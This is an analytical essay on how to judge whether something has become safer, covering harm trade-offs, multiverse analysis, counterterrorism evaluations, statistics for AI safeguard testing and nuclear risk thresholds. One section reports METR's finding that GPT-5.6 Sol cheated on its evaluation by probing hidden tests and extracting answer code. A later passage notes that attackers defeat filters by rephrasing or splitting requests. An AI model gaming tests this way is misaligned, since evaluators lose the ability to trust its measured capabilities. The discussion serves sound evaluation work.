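Many comparisons involve different kinds of harm that can't be ranked on a common scale. Suppose a new version of a chatbot complies with 4% of harmful test requests, down from 10% for the old version, but refuses 5% of harmless ones, up from 2%. The new version is better on the first measure and worse on the second, so neither version dominates.

Let *w* be the weight somebody gives to a percentage point of harmful compliance, and 1 − *w* the weight they give to a percentage point of mistaken refusal. The new version is better if:

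6 × *w* > 3 × (1 − *w*)

The new version is better when *w*, the weight on harmful compliance, is greater than one third. The break-even weight is always the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 3/(6 + 3). Instead of choosing *w*, the evaluator can report the break-even weight in words: "The new version is better for anyone who thinks a point of harmful compliance is more than half as bad as a point of mistaken refusal." Readers can usually tell whether they think this, even if they have never put a number on either harm.

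Break-even weights are uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain test results. If each version answered a separate set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the break-even weight of one third has a rough 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.48. Someone who gives harmful compliance a weight of at least 0.5 can be fairly confident that the new version is better by their weighting, but someone who gives it 0.4 would need a larger test to judge.

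The choice of units can mislead readers more than sampling error does, because a weight on percentage points doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose 1% of a million requests are harmful. The new version complies with 600 fewer harmful requests and refuses 29,700 more harmless ones, or about 50 mistaken refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. The break-even threshold of "more than half as bad" per percentage point therefore becomes "more than about 50 times as bad" per request. Both are correct, but a product manager who agreed to the first might hesitate at the second. If developers know the mix of requests, the per-request threshold is more useful to publish.

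With three or more kinds of harm, there is no single break-even weight, but the evaluator can often give two limits. Suppose the new version also leaks private information in 4% of privacy tests, up from 3%, and the three weights add up to one. The new version is better if harmful compliance has more than a third of the weight and worse if it has less than a seventh, however the rest is divided. Between these limits, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between privacy and mistaken refusals.

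Some people won't accept any exchange rate between harms. Atkinson describes a view on which inequality matters only when two situations are equal on poverty. Someone could view catastrophes and lesser harms the same way. For them, the new chatbot is better if it reduces catastrophic risk at all, however many recipes or homework questions it refuses. They have no break-even weight to compare, so the report should also give the results for each kind of harm separately.

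### Running every defensible combination

A result depends not only on how an evaluator defines safety but also on which cases they exclude, how they group the rest and how they grade unclear ones. In two related methods, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis, the evaluator runs every defensible combination of these choices and reports all the results.

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalyzing the data from a published psychology paper. The paper claimed that women's religious and political attitudes change with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Steegen et al. listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and which participants to leave out. To be fair to the original researchers, they took most of the alternatives from those researchers'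 other papers. After they removed combinations that contradicted one another, 120 remained for the paper's first study and 210 for its second.

The published result on religiosity in the first study was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 combinations produced a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did. The finding on social attitudes was more useful because significance depended almost entirely on how the researchers classified women who chose the questionnaire option "dating or involved with only one partner". If the researchers counted these women as single, the effect was almost always significant, and if they counted them as in relationships, it almost never was.

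A clearer question would have removed that choice and reduced the combinations to 40 and 70. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and it is often the most practical result of the exercise. Someone planning an evaluation can do it before collecting data, by finding the ambiguous category that the answer is likely to depend on and splitting it in two.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) list every reasonable specification, meaning one that fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and doesn't repeat another. They then sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each result. Finally, they test whether the results as a whole are stronger than chance would produce.

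Simonsohn and colleagues use the example of a paper which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Four critiques proposed analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, or specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to twelve more for a feminine name. Most estimates pointed in the direction the paper claimed, but only 37 supported its finding with statistical significance. Critics and defenders had been arguing over single specifications, when nearly 1,700 more could have been used as critiques. To test all the specifications together, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the names among the storms, so that any link with deaths was accidental, and reran every specification each time.

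In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against the "illusion of probability", the mistake of treating the share of results on one side as the probability that this side is right. In the invented country's table, armed groups' attacks on civilians fell, while their attacks on soldiers and the state's attacks on civilians rose. A definition of terrorism can include any combination of these three rows, which gives seven possible definitions, and terrorism rose under six of them. But that share gives every combination equal weight, even though one of the six counts only attacks on soldiers and another counts only attacks by the state, and hardly anyone defines terrorism in those ways.

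Steegen et al. suggested averaging the results as a reasonable first summary when all the choices seem equally plausible. That may be acceptable for arbitrary choices, such as between two sensible rules for excluding bad data. It makes little sense for definitions that people hold for moral reasons. If we average the interior minister's trend with the human rights lawyer's, neither person can tell from the result whether safety has improved under their own definition.

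A related objection is that options can be defensible without being interchangeable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler’s Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that analysts should pool only options they expect to be equivalent, for instance because the options measure the same thing. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give the example of a task scored either by the proportion of right answers or by a measure that corrects for a tendency to favor one answer. Both scores are commonly used, but they measure different abilities.

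For a disputed term such as "safety", an evaluator can separate the choice of definition from arbitrary choices about the data, such as whether to count several coordinated bombs as one attack. The evaluator reports a separate block of results for each definition and varies the arbitrary choices within it. If the results vary widely within a block, the data are too fragile to support a conclusion under that definition. If each block is stable but the blocks disagree, the dispute is about the definition, and better data processing won't settle it.

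### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a single scoring rule changed the result of an AI evaluation by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Most of the tasks involve software. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to get a better score as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

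| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The ranking may change too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the most generous rule, which counts cheating as success, makes its score many times higher. GPT-5.6 would not necessarily overtake Mythos under the generous rule, because a fair comparison would also count cheating by Mythos as success.

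Each rule measures something different, so an average of the three results would not be an estimate of anything. Scoring cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. This may understate its ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work honestly. Scoring cheating as success measures what the model can get the test to accept, which is some evidence of its skill at finding loopholes but little evidence of whether it could write a large program. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

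Some claims hold under all three rules. The lowest figure in any published interval is 5 hours, so anyone who would be concerned once AI can do hour-long tasks doesn't need to decide how to score cheating. Someone who would act only at 24 hours does need to decide, because the estimate is below 24 hours under the usual rule and above it under the other two.

METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement, and says its tasks are unreliable as far up as 270 hours. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Using other evidence is sensible when a test gives no stable result, but the conclusion then depends on evidence that outsiders can't fully check. METR's agreement with OpenAI also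 gave the company the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The best remedy is for METR to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. There would then be less cheating to classify, so the results under the three rules would be closer. Steegen et al. recommend the same kind of remedy for ambiguous questionnaires. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help.

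### Comparisons that stay undecided

The more dimensions an evaluator checks, the less often one period will be safer than another on all of them. If each dimension were equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the rest, two dimensions would move in the same direction half the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time. All twelve hazards in AILuminate would do so one time in 2,048. Real dimensions often move together, so agreement should be more common than this, but the weak correlations among tests of refusal, bias and similar properties suggest that it will still be too rare to rely on.

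Atkinson expected this and thought that "partial answers are better than no answers". He cites Amartya Sen, who also accepted rankings that leave some pairs undecided, and who warned against turning a real difficulty into "a picture of total disaster". The American figures support Atkinson's view. The lines could not show whether poverty was higher in 1974 or 1979, but they did show that it was higher in 1982 than in either earlier year, and the political argument of the time was mostly about that increase.

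An undecided comparison can also be useful to a minister. If the results disagree only for attacks with at least 100 deaths, arguing further about whether arson at an empty office is terrorism won't change the answer. The minister can concentrate on how much large attacks matter and whether one extra attack is evidence of a change.

A more serious weakness is that the results under every definition may rest on the same bad data. In the American figures for 2004, counts of civilian targets, military targets and bombings could all have risen because the larger staff recorded more incidents, and their agreement would not have shown that terrorism had increased. Checking many definitions guards against a convenient choice of definition, but not against a change in how the data are collected, or against developers who have trained a model on every test the evaluator uses.

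*N*(*x*) also doesn't show who suffers the harm. Attacks could fall at every severity across a country while rising in one province, and people there would be right to object to a report that everyone is safer. Atkinson deals with a similar problem among families, which need different amounts of money depending on their size, so he compares the years by both income and need. For attacks, a simpler precaution is to repeat the check for each province or group with enough events.

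### Who chooses the definitions

Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute in which both sides used specification curves. Orben and Przybylski studied three data sets on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology, and concluded that any connection was small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Both sides were open about their analyses, but they disagreed about which ones belonged in the set, and running all of them could not settle that.

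Someone who wants a particular verdict can therefore get it by choosing which definitions to include. A government can leave out a definition under which attacks rose, while its opponents can add one. The opponents' task is easier because they can define safety by any kind of event that happened in the second year but not the first. If a bakery was attacked only in the second year, for example, a definition that counts only attacks on bakeries shows a worsening. With no restriction on definitions, almost no country or AI model could be said to have become safer.

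One reply is to admit only definitions already used in a law, a published policy or official statistics. This rule would admit the seven official definitions in Wigle's table but exclude the bakery definition. It favours governments and companies, which write most of the official definitions. People without that power, such as residents of an occupied territory or teenagers who use a chatbot, may have a reasonable definition that no institution has adopted, so the evaluator should invite them to propose it.

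The tutorial *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) accepts that a single team can add or omit options selectively, and proposes collecting options from many people instead. Short and colleagues also list reviews of earlier research and panels of experts, but admit that every method involves some judgement. Whoever supplies the definitions, the evaluator should publish the set, with the reason for each exclusion, before seeing the results. A company can still propose a new definition later, but readers will know that it came after the results.

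Rohrer and colleagues report another suggestion, to treat every result from a justified analysis as possible, even if only one analysis produced it. This suits a researcher who is unsure which analysis is correct. Applied to definitions, it would let any party whose definition is admitted block the conclusion that things are "safer". An evaluator can avoid this by reporting which definitions support the verdict, not only whether all of them do. For the invented attacks in the severity table, the report might say: "The number of attacks with at least one death fell, as did the number with at least ten. The number with at least 100 rose from two to three. Anyone who thinks each further death matters at least as much as the one before should conclude that the second year was worse." A reader who disagrees with that conclusion can see which assumption to dispute.

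## Separating activity from results, and results from causes

When the figures improve under every definition, officials usually credit their own programme. To check that claim, an evaluator has to find out what the programme did, what changed in the world, and whether the programme caused the change.

### Nineteen tasks out of forty-four

In 2011 the US government adopted a plan for countering violent extremism, by which it meant steering people away from violence before they commit a crime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked the plan's 44 domestic tasks. According to GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2017), agencies had completed 19 by December 2016, were working on 23, and had not begun two. They had held outreach meetings and added material on extremism to police training, for example, but had done nothing in prisons.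 GAO could not determine whether this work had left the country better off than in 2011.

The completed tasks are outputs, or things a programme did. The auditors were looking for an outcome, which is a change in the world. An agency can complete all its outputs without achieving any outcome, since people may attend every meeting and still not change their views.

Disagreement over terms was only part of the problem. The auditors had a general definition of violent extremism, which was supporting or committing violent acts to achieve political, ideological, religious or social goals. They also had a count of fatal attacks by domestic extremists, which killed 225 people between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2016. They blamed the problem on the lack of a strategy with measurable outcomes. Nobody had said in advance what should change if the meetings and training worked, or by how much.

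The death count couldn't fill that gap, because 49 of the 225 deaths came from one attack on a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. If the gunman had failed, the total would have been more than a fifth lower without any change in the 44 tasks.

The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice accepted GAO's recommendations to write a strategy with measurable outcomes and set up a way to assess progress. They had assigned both jobs to a joint task force, which disbanded in 2017, and GAO eventually closed the recommendations as not implemented.

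The follow-up audit, GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2021), examined a newer strategy from the Department of Homeland Security. Its implementation plan had more than 500 milestones but no measures of whether the strategy was succeeding. The strategy fully included two of the seven elements GAO expects, partly included three, and left out two. One missing element was a discussion of outside factors, such as the economy or new technology, that could affect the results. Evaluators need to know about these factors to separate their effects from the programme's.

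By 2021 the lack of a definition was also part of the problem. The department had extended its work to "targeted violence", which includes attacks without a clear political motive, such as many school shootings. It called its own description of the term too broad and promised a better one by the end of 2020, but had not approved one by April 2021. GAO pointed out that without a definition, the department couldn't identify all its relevant activities or work out what it was spending on them. A shared definition would have let the department add up its spending and track a trend, but it would still have needed to decide what counted as success.

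### Incidents, attitudes and trends

Congress had received advice on measuring success ten years before the first audit, in the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism* (2007). It suggests sorting the evidence into three groups:

- Incidents are attacks, with their deaths, injuries and economic damage.
- Attitudes include public confidence in the government, hostility between communities, and willingness to go on resisting terrorists.
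- Trends are changes over time in incidents, attitudes and other things, such as a group's recruitment, leadership and ability to do damage.

The categories overlap, since a trend in attacks is made up of incidents. The scheme still prompts an evaluator to look beyond the number of attacks, and its warnings about how people misread the evidence are more useful than the categories themselves.

A government and the terrorists it is fighting can both claim progress and both be right. The government may point to a year without bombings, while the terrorists point to the money the government spent guarding thousands of possible targets. They are measuring different outcomes, so the evaluator has to say whose goals the report uses to judge progress.

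Officials may also rewrite their goals afterwards to match what happened. The US government cited the seizure of about $200 million in terrorist funds as progress, but nobody knew how far this had reduced the terrorists' ability to raise more. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of less than $500,000 for the cost of the September 2001 attacks. The seized money could have paid for at least 400 such operations, so a lack of money probably didn't limit the number of attacks. If officials had written down beforehand that seizures should lead to fewer or smaller attacks, they could have checked for that instead of relying on the dollar total.

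The service also warns that quiet may be only a "waiting period" before a jump in scale. Small bombings may continue at a steady rate until a group learns to make a much more destructive weapon. It therefore recommends tracking how close a group is to the next level by watching for signs such as access to a critical technology, new alliances, or a shift from single targets to mass casualties.

That advice is sound, but it can make a bad forecast impossible to refute. Someone who treats more attacks as proof of danger, and fewer attacks as proof that terrorists are preparing something worse, will never have to change their mind. To avoid this, the evaluator can say in advance which findings would be warning signs and which would be reassuring. A halt in attacks is more reassuring if there is also good evidence that the group has lost its bomb-makers and recruits.

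### Seven studies out of 20,000

We can know that attacks fell without knowing why. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched for research that tried to answer this question. They wrote the review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that assesses evidence on social policy.

The reviewers found over 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 seemed as if they might involve an evaluation. Closer reading reduced these to 80, and then to the 21 that made at least a weak attempt to connect a measure with an effect. Only ten of those had a moderately rigorous design. The reviewers kept seven and set aside three medical studies, on smallpox vaccination, nerve gas and anthrax, because those belonged to a much larger medical literature.

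The shortage arose because most of the publications did not test whether anything worked. A strict definition of terrorism was not the reason, since the reviewers accepted any study whose authors described its subject as terrorism, even when this contradicted official definitions.

Six of the seven studies used interrupted time series, and the seventh used a related method. In an interrupted time series, researchers project the trend in attacks from before a measure took effect and treat the difference between the projected and actual numbers as the measure's effect. The seven studies produced 86 findings, which the reviewers grouped by type of measure and averaged where a group had enough findings.

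| Measure | Average change in events per period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors and airport screening: hijackings | Down 6.3 | Down 8.8 to down 3.1 |
| Metal detectors and airport screening: other attacks | Up 6.8 | Up 3.7 to up 9.8 |
| Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats | Down 0.5 | Down 2.2 to up 1.3 |
| Military retaliation, short run | Up 15.3 | Up 3.5 to up 27.2 |

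Harsher punishment for hijackers had no discernible effect, though only one study had examined it. UN resolutions also had no discernible effect, except for one on hijacking that coincided with the introduction of metal detectors. The findings on retaliation come from Israeli strikes and the 1986 American raid on Libya. The increase in terrorism after the Libyan raid consisted mostly of threats, minor bombings and attacks without casualties, and the researchers found no discernible long-run effect.

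Lum and colleagues present the averages as illustrations only. Most of the studies counted attacks per quarter, but one used months and another years, so "6.3 events" doesn't refer to one fixed length of time. Several studies also came from the same researchers and used much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The interval for embassies includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

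Metal detectors give the clearest example of why the choice of outcome matters. An airport authority that counts only hijackings will report a success, even though there was no clear change in attacks overall. The average effect across hijackings and other attacks was a fall of 1.0, with an interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0. The likely explanation is displacement, in which attackers who can no longer hijack planes turn to bombings or hostage-taking.

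The evidence suggests displacement but doesn't prove it. Other attacks may have increased in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports, and a time series can't fully rule that out. The evidence would be stronger if the increase came mainly from groups that used to hijack planes, while groups that had never done so attacked about as often as before.

If we take the averages at face value, the detectors are worthwhile even under complete displacement for anyone who thinks a hijacking is more than about 1.1 times as bad as one of the attacks that replaced it. Plenty of people would accept that, because a hijacked airliner endangers a hundred or more people and many of the other attacks were far smaller.

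US law makes this kind of effect easy to miss. The 1993 act that requires agencies to measure their performance defines an outcome measure as an assessment of a program's results "compared to its intended purpose". Airport screening was intended to stop hijackings, so an agency could follow the definition exactly without counting a bombing in a city centre.

In their review, Lum and colleagues also complained that when Congress asked GAO about counterterrorism strategies in 2004, it had GAO check whether the strategies set goals, assigned responsibilities and so on, without linking any programme to a result. GAO's 2021 audit has much the same limit, because a strategy could contain all seven elements and still fail. Without the missing performance measures, though, nobody could tell whether it had failed.

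### Measuring radicalisation instead of attacks

Researchers have done more evaluations since 2006. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, found 68 impact evaluations and two systematic reviews of work by police, courts and prisons. Of these 70 studies, 58 examined policing. Only 14 measured terrorist incidents, and very few measured radicalisation. Many measured things closer to outputs, such as how well investigators detect guilt or whether agencies share information.

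Part of the reason is that attacks are too rare for an ordinary trial. Suppose one in 500 people referred to a prevention programme would otherwise commit an act of violence, and the programme halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 23,500 people in the programme and as many outside it. Prevention programmes are unlikely to have that many participants, so researchers measure something more common.

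Reviewers therefore have to decide what else counts as radicalisation. In *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025) reviewed programmes for people up to age 19. In their protocol, the plan they published before the review, they accept that no single measure of effectiveness exists. They separate radical attitudes (thinking violence for a cause is justified), intentions (being willing to take part) and behaviour (taking part).

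A programme can change one of these without changing the others. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, a Campbell review by Carthy and colleagues, covers 19 studies of messages meant to weaken extremist ideas. Twelve were randomised trials, a great improvement on the time series of 2006, but most participants were school and university students. According to the summary in a later protocol, *Government‐Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, the messages slightly reduced risk factors such as hostility to other groups but did not clearly reduce intention to act violently. Attempts at persuasion also provoked some resistance.

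The headline "counter-narratives reduce radicalisation" would be true if radicalisation meant having those risk factors, but unsupported if it meant intending violence. *Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation*, another review protocol, lists outcomes ranging from terrorism-related arrests to confidence in democratic systems. Distrust of democracy may be worth reducing for its own sake, but most people who distrust it will never attack anyone. Arrest counts are hard to interpret because they can rise when more people break the law or when the police work harder.

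Success in a trial may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver, in *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, distinguish efficacy (success in laboratory studies) from effectiveness (success in the real world), and think the conditions for effectiveness remain poorly understood. Lewis and Marsden (2025), in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, reach a similar conclusion about programmes that assess people individually and arrange support for them. They identified things that help staff run these programmes, including trust and expertise, but the programmes' effectiveness "remains poorly understood". Almost twenty years after the first Campbell review, researchers know more about how to deliver this work than about whether it prevents violence.

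### Safeguards, test results and harm

A developer's claims about AI safety can be sorted in much the same way as the government's claims about extremism.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard adopted | The developer has installed a filter for requests about weapons | Whether the filter stops anything |
| Test result | The filter blocks 98% of the prompts in a test | Whether real users write prompts like those, and what they do after a refusal |
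| Harm in the world | Fewer people suffer attacks that somebody planned with the model's help | Whether the filter caused the fall |

Only the last row is the kind of outcome that matters to the public. A test result is better evidence than a list of safeguards because it shows that a safeguard does something under known conditions. But it is closer to a violence-prevention programme's effect on attitudes, which may or may not reduce violence. Even an uplift trial measures what people can do with a model, not how often they try to do it.

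Many developers can fill in the first two rows but have little to put in the third. That is understandable for a catastrophe that has never happened, but less so for fraud, harassment or bad medical advice, which happen often enough to count. If a developer reports only safeguards and tests for these harms, the evaluator should ask what it has done to look for actual cases.

### What would show that a safeguard worked

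To show that a safeguard reduced harm, the evaluator has to estimate how much harm there would have been without it. The figure from the month before the safeguard is a poor estimate, because developers often add safeguards after an unusually bad month, and a more ordinary month is likely to follow whatever they do. The same problem arises when a government changes its policy after a massacre.

A randomised comparison can separate a new filter's effect from other causes. The developer turns on the filter for a random half of its accounts, and reviewers check a sample of conversations from both halves without knowing which half each came from. Both halves face the same news, season and model, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the filter.

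The comparison can still mislead if people blocked by the filter get their answers elsewhere. Suppose each half would normally produce 100 harmful answers a week. The filter blocks 30 in its half, and everyone it blocks gets the same answer through an account without it. The reviewers find 70 harmful answers in one half and 130 in the other, so the filter seems to cut harm by 46%, but the total is still 200. The metal detectors raised the same problem. If the blocked users had instead gone to another company's model, the developer's own count would have fallen, but the total across both companies would not have changed.

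Randomising whole countries or large organisations, rather than single accounts, makes it harder for people to move between the groups. The developer can introduce the filter everywhere, but in random order, so that places still waiting for it serve as a comparison for those that already have it. To look for users who leave its service altogether, the developer would need figures from other developers or from the police, hospitals or banks that see the resulting harm.

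If the developer has already chosen where to start, the evaluator can compare changes instead of levels. Take these invented rates of harmful answers per million conversations:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the new filter | 40 | 24 | Down 16 |
| Region without it | 50 | 40 | Down 10 |

Harm fell in both regions, so the filter can't account for the whole fall of 16. If harm in the first region would have fallen by 10 without the filter, as it did in the second, it would have reached 30, and the filter prevented 6 harmful answers per million. If it would have fallen by the same percentage as in the second, it would have reached 32, and the filter prevented 8. The figures can't show which assumption is right. Several months of data from before the change would help, because they would show whether harm in the two regions had been rising and falling together.

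For the most serious dangers, a developer can't responsibly leave half its users without a safeguard it believes works. It can instead replay recorded requests through the old and new filters, or hire experts to attack both versions in a closed setting, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. These comparisons can establish that the new filter blocks more attempts of the kinds tested, but not how many attacks it prevented, so a careful report would claim only the former.

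### What an absence of events proves

Developers sometimes have no failures to compare. A model may complete 1,000 test runs without once helping with a dangerous request, but this does not show that it never will.

Suppose the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, and that each has the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

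(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. Since *e*<sup>−3</sup> is almost exactly 0.05, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*.

With 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to one failure in a million would take about three million clean runs. The bound is the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still be unsurprising. The actual rate may be far lower or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

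A clean record is also weak evidence of improvement. If last year's model failed twice in 1,000 runs and this year's didn't fail at all, the difference could be due to chance. If both models had the same failure rate, both failures would still come from the old one a quarter of the time. With five failures for the old model and none for the new, that chance drops to one in 32, which is much stronger evidence.

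The same formula applies to time, if events arrive at a constant average rate. For a country that has gone ten years without a mass-casualty attack, the upper bound is 3/10 a year, or about one attack every three years, which few people would call safe. The ten years are still evidence against an average rate of one attack a year, because at that rate the chance of seeing no attacks in a decade would be about one in 22,000.

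### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The calculation depends on independent, similar trials, and the use of an AI model by the public provides neither.

Test runs are often not fully independent, so counting them can overstate the evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 prompts 20 times each, for 1,000 runs, and sees no failures. If the model nearly always treats the same prompt the same way, the evidence is closer to 50 runs, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Drawing new prompts is usually more informative than repeating old ones.

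Failures in use are connected too. When one person finds wording that defeats a filter and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it. A failure that never occurred in a million conversations may then happen many times in one afternoon. Someone who gets a refusal can also keep rephrasing the request until it works or they give up.

The mix of requests may also change. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a skilled attacker, and the model fails on half of those requests and no others. A random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none from a skilled attacker. The overall failure rate is one in 20,000, well within the bound of 0.3%. If word spreads and skilled attackers come to send one request in 100, the failure rate rises to one in 200, or 0.5%. That exceeds the bound even though the model hasn't changed, because the bound applied only to the original mix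 of requests.

Failures can also go unrecorded. If monitors detect only one harmful answer in five, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers becomes five times as high, or 1.5% after 1,000 conversations with none recorded. A developer can measure how much its monitors miss by planting known harmful answers among the ones they check, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

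The greatest difficulty in evaluating safeguards against catastrophic misuse is that nobody knows the number of attempts. A year in which no one used an AI model to make a biological weapon may have included a hundred serious attempts that safeguards stopped, or none. A hundred stopped attempts would be good evidence that the safeguards work, but a year without attempts would be no evidence either way. Even a billion harmless conversations wouldn't help, because they contain nothing for the safeguards to stop.

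Evaluators can learn more from failures at the steps that lead to a catastrophe than from catastrophes themselves, because those failures are more common. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past a filter and then past a team that reviews suspicious accounts, and tests show that each misses one case in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss one case in 10,000. But a patient attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking questions may deceive both at once, and the combined rate could then be as high as one in 100. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives an untested estimate that may be far too low. To measure the combined rate, the evaluator needs to send the same disguised requests through both and count how many get past.

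## Deciding what is safe enough and reporting the verdict

"Safe enough" is a judgement about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose an evaluator sends disguised requests through a filter and a review team, and one in 2,000 gets past both. That rate may be fine if the requests are for erotic stories, but far too high if they ask how to make nerve agents.

The judgement also depends on who bears the risk and how they benefit from taking it. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 may be acceptable for treating cancer but not hay fever. The engineers' definition of safety, freedom from risk that is not tolerable, leaves this decision to whoever sets the tolerable level. In some older fields, regulators have set that level as a number.

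### The 0.1% rule for reactors

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years without quantifying the risk they were accepting. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk until 1975.

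After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals. The commission adopted its final version in August 1986, after seven years of proposals and a two-year trial. It has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
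- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Guidance that the NRC endorses for advanced reactors converts these into 5 deaths per 10 million people per year and 2 per million. The background risks in the table are calculated backwards from those figures. The populations are invented.

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
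|---|---|---|
| Background risk per person per year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.1% of that risk | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| People living in the area | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths a year from other causes of this kind | 2 | 400 |
| Average deaths the objective allows | 1 in 500 years | 2 in 5 years |

The commission chose 0.1% because it thought the figure low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It did not derive the figure from anything, and it added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

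Whether a plant meets the objective depends on the area used for averaging as well as the percentage. The present objective averages the added cancer risk over ten miles, while an earlier version of the policy averaged it over 50. Suppose a plant adds a risk of 5 in a million within ten miles and almost none beyond, and a tenth of the people within 50 miles live in the inner area. The plant fails the present objective, but its added risk averaged over 50 miles is 0.5 in a million, so it easily passes the earlier version. Both versions limit the risk to an average individual, so a plant beside a city can cause many more deaths than one in the countryside and still comply.

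The advisory committee's 1980 draft was more explicit about what people get in return for the risk. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For a reactor generating the same amount of electricity, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent an early death, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. The final policy kept a general comparison with other ways of generating electricity but left out the dollar amounts.

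The safety goals also leave out land contamination. The commission's staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much damage contamination can do to a society, and the question came up again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the goals still cover only deaths from accidents and cancer. A plant could meet both goals even if an accident there would leave a town uninhabitable after everyone had escaped.

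The NRC does not license individual plants by these numbers. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk calculations were too uncertain for that and told staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough.

### The British bands of tolerable risk

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risk into three regions. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this division to HSE's work on nuclear power. "ALARP" means "as low as reasonably practicable". Risktec, a safety consultancy, gives the figures that hazardous industries generally use for a person's yearly risk of death.

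| Region | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

Most of the argument concerns the middle region, where a company must keep reducing the risk. British regulators expect it to pay for each further measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The leading case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE, the court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

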